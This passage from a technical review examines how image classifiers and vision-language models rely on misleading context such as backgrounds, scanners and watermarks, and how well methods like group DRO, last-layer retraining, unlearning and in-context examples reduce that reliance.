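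Agarwal and colleagues provide some evidence about real doctors. In half of their conditions, radiologists also received predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Combining both sources optimally would have given an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

To find out why, the researchers modelled each radiologist's final log-odds:

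final log-odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + d × radiologist's own log-odds

A radiologist who combined the information correctly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to their own knowledge. In the model that best fit the data, b was smaller than d, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In that model, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same radiograph.

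In the researchers' theory, radiologists who give the AI too little weight do no worse than they would without it, but those who ignore the overlap between its evidence and their own can do worse. In the experiment, radiologists became less accurate when the AI was uncertain, which offset the benefit when it was confident that a disease was absent. This supports the concern about double-counting, but they mainly double-counted evidence in the radiograph. The experiment did not test whether doctors also count a patient's age twice.

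*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to suggest when the problem is serious. If the AI and the doctor share little information, the AI helps even a doctor who ignores the overlap. If they share more, a weak AI can make the doctor's decisions worse, even though its predictions are informative. An image model that gets much of its accuracy from facts in the patient's notes is therefore a poor adviser to someone who has read them.

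Badgeley and colleagues conclude that hidden context is undesirable in a model that advises a radiologist but harmless in one that acts alone. The second claim is too strong. Although nobody combines an autonomous model's answer with the patient's age, a model that relies on context can still fail when the hospital buys a new scanner.

### Three tests for acceptable context

One possible test is whether the link between the context and the answer is stable across settings. This would rule out using the model of scanner to predict fractures, because that link depends on how one hospital directs its patients. But it would accept a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung, even though a neural network that relies on drains could miss untreated patients. It would also rule out local prevalence because it varies between hospitals, yet doctors are right to take it into account. A network can use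 a prior that changes, such as prevalence, if somebody keeps it up to date.

Another test is whether the user knows that the model uses the context. That knowledge would help a doctor avoid adjusting for age twice, but knowing what a model uses may not be enough. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologists had learned that the AI used only the radiograph, seen 50 examples of its output and answered questions about the instructions. They still seem to have treated its predictions as independent of their own.

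Users may also know that a model has context it should not use at all. Wongso and colleagues gave six models the coordinates or names of places and asked them to rate the residents' intelligence, morality, work ethic, likability and attractiveness. All six gave lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality, which the researchers used as a sign of poverty. Whoever entered the location knew the model had it, but that doesn't make the ratings fair.

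Under a causal test, a model would be allowed to use context only if it helps cause the outcome. A model that predicts hip fractures could therefore use age, because old age weakens bones, but not the scanner, which doesn't cause fractures. The test also excludes data that exist because of a clinician's decision, such as an order for a lactate test, which doesn't cause sepsis. But it allows age even when the model's user will also factor it in, so that age counts twice. It also excludes some harmless and useful context. Turning a photograph upside down doesn't change which animal it shows or the prior probability of each animal, but a model that is given the rotation can interpret the animal's shape more accurately.

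All three tests leave out who will use the answer. The same age information can improve an automatic system that decides which radiographs to read first, but mislead a doctor who adjusts for age again. A better rule is to use context when the prior is right for the setting, the user can separate the prior's effect from that of the evidence, and using the context is fair for the decision in question.

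Badgeley and colleagues suggest giving a model the image and the patient's traits as separate inputs, so that it could show how much each contributed to the risk score. If a woman past the menopause was taking hormone therapy, her doctor could then reduce the amount that menopause had added to her score.

### Inferring the context first

A model can also infer the context itself and then take it into account. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) does this with CLIP models. Suppose a photograph shows a land bird against water, and CLIP must choose between "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". The water pushes it towards the wrong sentence. Adding "on water" to both sentences should make the background fit them equally well, so that the choice depends on the bird.

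The model does not know the background in advance, so it estimates the probability of each one and averages the answers:

P(class | image) = sum over contexts of P(class | image, context) × P(context | image)

This equation holds for any consistent set of probabilities. If CLIP's probabilities were exact, the calculation would give the same answer as classifying the image directly, so any improvement must come from how the extra words change CLIP's imperfect scores.

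An and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs that they had altered in 13 ways, such as by turning them upside down or blurring them. Adding the correct description of the alteration raised accuracy by an average of 1.16 percentage points. A wrong description raised it by 0.57 points and a random string of characters by 0.64, so about half of the small gain did not come from knowing the context.

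The effects were much larger on Waterbirds, where the background often misleads the model. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of images for four CLIP models.

| Image encoder | No context (%) | "On land" or "on water" (%) | Longer list of backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 35.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3 | 66.1 | 60.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8 | 16.1 | 41.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.6 | 44.9 | 61.1 |

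With only two backgrounds, the method greatly helped one model, hardly affected two and made one worse. The longer list, which included backgrounds such as forest, helped all four but lowered their average accuracy by 0.2 to 8.7 points.

An and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to wording. Someone also has to choose the possible contexts and describe them in words that CLIP can match to images. This is easy for land and water, but much harder for a camera's compression settings or the look of one hospital's radiographs.

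## How can reliance on context be reduced, and how well do the methods work?

If only the prevalence of each answer has changed, correcting the prior may be enough. If a model receives the context as a separate input, its users can adjust for it. Often, however, the context is mixed into the pixels and may stop predicting the answer. Researchers then try to make the network rely on it less by changing the training data, the loss or the features it uses to answer. Most of these methods work only if someone already knows which context is misleading.

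### Changing the training data

The simplest approach is to stop the context from predicting the label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds. Accuracy on the worst group was 73.8% when the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, and 91.9% when it matched in half of them.

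Researchers can balance the backgrounds in Waterbirds without losing images because every picture is a composite. With real photographs, balancing often means discarding images of the common combinations. Li, Evtimov and colleagues measured the effect of discarding images from UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). In their training set, the background and the second object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. Both matched in 90.25% of the images, and neither did in 0.25%. There are four combinations for each type of car, so cutting them all to the size of the smallest keeps only 1% of the images. This raised accuracy on cars with two misleading cues from 28.4% to 64.8%, but lowered accuracy under the training conditions from 97.6% to 71.1%.

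Deleting the background from training images works less well than one might expect. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on grey but 75.2% on ordinary Waterbirds pictures, hardly better than that of the network trained with misleading backgrounds. The network had never seen backgrounds, so it had not learned to ignore them. Replacing each background with a variety of others is therefore probably better than removing it, unless backgrounds can also be removed when the model is in use, as they could be for the wildlife photographs that Beery and colleagues cropped.

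### Changing the objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so rare groups have little influence on it. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a water bird on land. A network could get all 56 wrong and still classify 98.8% of the images correctly.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over the network's weights, the maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)

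*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds to test this method, which minimizes the largest average loss on any group. Each group is one combination of label and context. No mixture of the groups can produce a higher average loss than the worst group does, so the method guards against changes in how common each combination is. This guarantee doesn't cover a context that appears in none of the groups, such as a new scanner. The method needs a group label for every training image, but the finished model can be used without them.

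| Training settings on Waterbirds | Ordinary training, average (%) | Ordinary training, worst group (%) | Group DRO, average (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

With standard settings, group DRO helped somewhat on Waterbirds but not at all on CelebA, where it and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Once a large network has memorised the exceptions, its training loss is close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. To make group DRO work, Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training early.

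Comparing the two methods within a row exaggerates the benefit, because these settings make ordinary training much worse on the rare groups. A fairer comparison uses each method's best worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, this rises from 60.0% to 86.0%, while average accuracy falls from 97.3% to 93.2%. On CelebA, it rises from 41.1% to 88.3%, while the average falls from 94.8% to 91.8%. These are large gains for a modest loss in average accuracy, but they require somebody to have labelled the context.

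Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs to know only which environment each training example came from, such as which hospital. It looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the loss R in each environment:

R + λ × (slope of R as the network's outputs are scaled up or down)²

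λ sets the strength of the penalty. If scaling the outputs would lower the loss in some environment, the classifier is not optimal there and the slope is not zero.

Colored MNIST shows how the method can separate shape from colour. In one part of the training data, colour matches the label 90% of the time, so the best log-odds to assign to colour alone are 2.20. In the other part, colour matches the label 80% of the time and the best log-odds are 1.39, so no single rule based on colour is optimal in both. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both parts, so a rule that assigns shape log-odds of 1.10 is optimal in both and incurs no penalty. When the relationship between colour and label was reversed in the test, the method was about 67% accurate, while a model that classified perfectly by shape would have scored 75%.

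Invariant risk minimisation has proved less reliable elsewhere. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2020 that it can fail even in a simple linear setting unless there are more training environments than dimensions of misleading context. They also showed that in a non-linear setting, a network can almost satisfy the method's penalty and still behave like an ordinarily trained network on data unlike the training set. In the same year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many such methods on seven datasets, each with data from several sources. No method, including invariant risk minimisation, beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one percentage point.

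The principle also permits any context that is equally informative in all the training environments, as portable scanners might be for pneumonia.

### Changing the features

Another approach is to separate an object from its usual companion inside the network. In COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs, 2,209 training images show skis with a person and only 29 show skis alone. To find pairs like this, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, first divided a classifier's average probability for an object when another object was present by its average probability when that other object was absent. They then selected the 20 pairs with the highest ratios.

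Their first method uses class activation maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the score for a class. During training, it multiplies the map for skis by the map for the person at each position and adds the products to the loss, which penalizes maps that highlight the same place. The network could avoid the penalty by moving either map to an irrelevant part of the image, so another term keeps each map close to the one from an earlier, ordinary network. The method needs labels for the objects in each image but not their locations.

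The second method divides the network's features into two halves. Images of skis without a person train only the first half and receive extra weight, while all other images train both halves. The finished network uses both halves for every image, so it can still use the person as a clue when there is one.

The table gives mean average precision, which is higher when images that contain the object rank above those that don't. It also depends on how many images contain the object, so the two columns are not comparable.

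| Method | Object without its companion | Object with its companion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Deleting training images that show both | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| Tenfold weight on objects without their companion | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Penalty on overlapping maps | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| Splitting the features | 28.8 | 66.0 |

The overlap penalty gained only 1.9 points on objects without their companion. Separating the maps does not fully separate the information, because the features at one position in a convolutional network also depend on the surrounding pixels. Simple reweighting gave the best result on objects without their companion, but splitting the features had the advantage of losing almost no performance when the companion was present.

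Singh and colleagues also tested the trained networks on UnRel, a separate collection of unusual scenes, such as a cat on a skateboard. The score rose from 42.0 with ordinary training to 45.3 with the overlap penalty and 52.1 with split features. This is better evidence than another test on COCO-Stuff would be, but only three of the affected categories appeared in both collections.

### Retraining only the last layer

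A network may have learned the right features but given them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training networks on Waterbirds and then showing them birds on grey backgrounds. One network had 73.8% accuracy on the worst group of ordinary pictures and 93.7% on grey backgrounds. Another, trained only on pictures in which the background always matched the bird, scored 38.4% on ordinary pictures and 94% on grey backgrounds.

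These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned about birds before training on Waterbirds. But the result also held for networks without this earlier training, on images that stacked a simple digit on top of a harder picture. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied on it so completely that their worst-group accuracy was 0%. For two of the three kinds of picture, a new classifier trained on the networks' features could still identify the harder picture well. The exception was photographs of cars and trucks, the kind Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias.

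Last-layer retraining uses these neglected features. It retrains only the network's final layer, which turns the features into an answer, on a small set of images with balanced context. This takes minutes on one graphics processor, and only the small set needs context labels. The balanced images should be new to the network, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training images gave significantly worse results.

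The method cannot recover information that the last layer never receives. On UrbanCars, even with labels for both cues, it raised accuracy on cars with two misleading cues from 28.4% to only 44.5%. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024), Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrained the classifier on features selected from all layers and reported significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

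### When nobody has labelled the context

If misleading cues are usually simple, a very small network should find them first. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, train such a network and use it to weight the examples for a larger one:

weight of an image = 1 − probability that the small network gives to the correct label

An image that the small network classifies with 98% confidence gets a weight of 0.02, and one at 60% gets 0.40. The second image therefore counts 20 times as much in the large network's training.

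To test the method, the researchers took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and added a shortcut to 30% of the images, either a coloured line three pixels long or a faint pattern of noise. A classifier given only the small network's weights could tell which images contained the line with 91.5% accuracy. With a large network's weights, accuracy was 70.0%, the same as always answering that there was no line. With the small network's weights, the large network did about equally well whether the shortcut was helpful, absent or misleading.

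Choosing the small network is difficult. If it is too capable, it also learns the target evidence, and the method suppresses useful images. The benefit was indeed smaller for classes that are easy to tell apart. Dagaev and colleagues also suggest treating a small network's success as a warning that the data contain a shortcut, but this signal is ambiguous. On coloured digits, their small network scored 97.0% and the large one 99.9%, but the small one also scored 90.8% on ordinary digits without the colour cue.

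*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen language model to guide an image classifier in two ways, neither of which requires knowing what the shortcut is. One version trains the classifier to produce similar image features for classes with similar descriptions. The other passes the image features through a block of the language model before classification.

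The gains were large on a version of CelebA in which hair colour and gender were strongly linked. Accuracy on women who were not blond rose from 27.7% to 47.7% with the first version and 53.8% with the second. On Waterbirds, accuracy on water birds pictured on land rose only from 12.5% to 18.2% with the first version and 20.2% with the second. The second version also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 93.4%.

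### Unlearning in vision-language models

A trained vision-language model has already absorbed its associations, and few users could train it again from scratch. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents PURGE, a method that tries to remove associations between objects and their backgrounds by further training a small part of the model. It asks questions such as "Is there a boat in the image?" about two sets of pictures. In the most successful version, the set to retain shows the object without its usual surroundings, and the set to forget shows the surroundings without the object. The loss is:

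loss on the retain set + λ × penalty on the forget set

The penalty grows as the model's probability of answering "yes" to a forget picture rises relative to the original model's. The method therefore penalises the model for reporting a boat in an empty harbour and rewards it for finding one in an unusual place.

The paper tests three vision-language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On its own set of objects and contexts, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6, from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5. In a separate test on pictures with the usual cues but not the object, unlearning lowered the rate of falsely reporting the object from 56.0% to 19.8%.

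On 2,400 questions from MM-SpuBench, a benchmark of misleading cues, LLaVA-1.6 corrected 464 of its errors and made only 18 new ones. But the size of this gain is uncertain, because the paper gives the model's final accuracy as 78.3% in one place and 71.9% in another.

The comparisons with untouched models also don't show how much of the improvement came from unlearning. Any extra practice with such questions might have helped. A test on Waterbirds with a CLIP model separates the two better:

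| CLIP model on Waterbirds | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.8 | 44.9 |
| Ordinary further training on data derived for the method | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| PURGE | 90.9 | 79.6 |

Ordinary further training on suitable data was enough to get most of the improvement on the worst group. PURGE's main advantage over this was that average accuracy did not fall.

### Examples in the prompt

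A user can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put solved examples in the prompt before the question. For example, before asking how many legs a peacock has in a picture where it has three, they might show the model a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, each with the correct count.

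The five tasks were counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging an object's direction, and judging its position relative to another object. The expected answer was correct for 650 of the pictures and wrong for 510. The table shows how the accuracy of two Qwen3-VL models changed when the prompt contained 16 examples.

| Model and task | Change on unexpected pictures (percentage points) | Change on ordinary pictures (percentage points) |
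|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights, all tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 |
| 235 billion weights, all tasks | +27.2 | +2.9 |
| 32 billion weights, counting | +32.6 | −7.0 |
| 235 billion weights, counting | +29.4 | −6.3 |

Five models from different families, each with roughly 30 billion weights, gained between 9.7 and 30.3 points across all the pictures. Smaller Qwen3-VL models gained less, and one with 8 billion weights got worse at judging the direction of objects in unexpected pictures.

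Wang and colleagues argue that the models could already detect the right answer but that prior expectations overrode it. With examples in the prompt, the models attended less to parts of the image that encoded "peacock" and more to parts that encoded the legs. When the researchers then blocked the parts that encoded the expected answer, without giving examples, the counting accuracy of another model, Gemma-4-31B, rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less.

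The examples may also have shifted the models' priors. Where possible, half of them showed unexpected pictures, which could have made a model assign a higher probability to unusual numbers of legs in this test. Under Bayes' rule, weakening the prior has the same effect on the answer as strengthening the evidence. The drop in accuracy on ordinary animals in the counting task fits this explanation. A prompt with many examples of five-legged dogs might therefore be a poor choice for photographs of real animals.

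Examples did not make up for a weak visual skill. When the models counted 8 to 16 simple shapes, with no animal to mislead them, examples helped for some numbers and hurt for others.

### When there are several shortcuts

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but real images usually contain many cues. Li and colleagues used UrbanCars, which has two cues, to test what happens when a method targets only one of them. Each accuracy in the table is the accuracy under training conditions minus the drop they reported.

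| Training method | Training conditions (%) | Only background misleading (%) | Only second object misleading (%) | Both misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, second object labelled | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

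Group DRO with labels for the background alone made the network much better at handling a misleading background but much worse at handling a misleading second object. Labels for the second object alone had the reverse effect. A network that can no longer rely on one easy cue can still use the other, which predicts the training labels 95% of the time. Last-layer retraining and balancing by one cue had the same side effect. Accuracy when both cues were misleading still rose by more than 10 points.

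Methods that guess which images contain a shortcut were no safer. One of them, EIIL, bases its guesses on a partly trained network. After one pass through the data, that network relied mainly on the background. EIIL then reduced the drop caused by a misleading background from 15.3 points to 4.2, but increased the drop caused by a misleading second object from 11.2 to 24.7. After two passes, the network relied more on the second object, and EIIL instead reduced the object drop to 6.8 points and increased the background drop to 21.5.

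Li and colleagues also found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Their test set, ImageNet-W, adds a similar watermark to every validation image. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the tested models. In a standard network it fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, with many objects misclassified as cartons. The watermark also affected CLIP models, whose web training data contain watermarked cartons too.

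The evidence that suppressing one shortcut strengthens another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars, where the changes were often much larger. Training with altered textures or backgrounds increased the watermark's effect on accuracy for cartons from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so this is a difference of three images, and the largest increase for any method, to 38 points, is a difference of four. On the other measures, most methods that increased reliance on a shortcut did so by one percentage point or less. EIIL was an exception: it increased the drop in overall accuracy caused by the watermark from 25.4 to 33.5 points, and the drop on a set of artistic renditions from 56.2 to 61.4 points. However, it also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.4% to 71.6%.

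Last Layer Ensemble, the researchers' own method, did well on both. It trains several final layers on the same features, each with images altered in one way, such as new backgrounds or added watermarks. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image resembles, and that estimate sets how much weight each final layer gets. The method needs no context labels for individual images, but someone must list the shortcuts and build an alteration for each. The tests used the same kinds of shortcut, so they don't show how well the method handles a shortcut missing from the list.

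Tests of the 2026 methods described above do not show whether this problem has a general solution. Gowda and colleagues used datasets that each have one known shortcut, and the Waterbirds test of PURGE varies only the background. In each of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the image contradicts one expectation. None of these tests could show whether a model had switched to a second cue. Some of the CLIP-type models that Sarridis and colleagues audited did well on UrbanCars when both cues were misleading, but those models had never trained on its skewed images.

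### Comparing requirements and costs

| Method | What someone must know | Change where context was useful | Where the gain appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing by discarding images | Context of every training image | 97.6% to 71.1% (UrbanCars) | Benchmark with known shortcuts |
| Group DRO | Context of every training image | 97.3% to 93.2% (Waterbirds) | Benchmarks with known shortcuts |
| Splitting features | Labels for both objects | 66.2 to 66.0 (precision score) | COCO-Stuff, and three categories in a separate collection |
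| Last-layer retraining | Context of a small balanced set | 97.6% to 89.7% (UrbanCars) | Benchmarks with known shortcuts |
| Weights from a small network | How small the network should be | Slight loss | Photographs with planted shortcuts |
| Last Layer Ensemble | List of shortcuts and ways to alter them | 97.6% to 96.7% (UrbanCars) | Benchmarks with known shortcuts |
| PURGE | Objects and their usual surroundings | 90.8% to 90.9% (average, Waterbirds) | Benchmarks and its own test set |
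| Examples in the prompt | Solved examples of the task | Loss of 1.6 points (32-billion-weight model) | Images made to contradict expectations |

The performance losses come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. They also depend on how strongly the context predicted the label and on whether the model could recognize the target evidence well enough to do without the context.

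Knowing a benchmark's shortcut also helps researchers decide when to stop training. In their UrbanCars experiments, Li and colleagues made this choice by checking worst-group accuracy on images with labelled context, even for methods that needed no such labels in training. Developers who don't know the shortcut, as is usually the case in a hospital, can't make that check.

None of the gains in the table was measured at a new hospital or camera location. The closest evidence from real sites comes from cropping wildlife photographs and from work by Filiot and colleagues, who trained a pathology model further and tested it on tissue from hospitals that had supplied no images for that training. In both cases, the researchers had a good idea of what differed between sites. The wildlife photographs differed in scenery, and the pathology slides differed in how they were stained and scanned.
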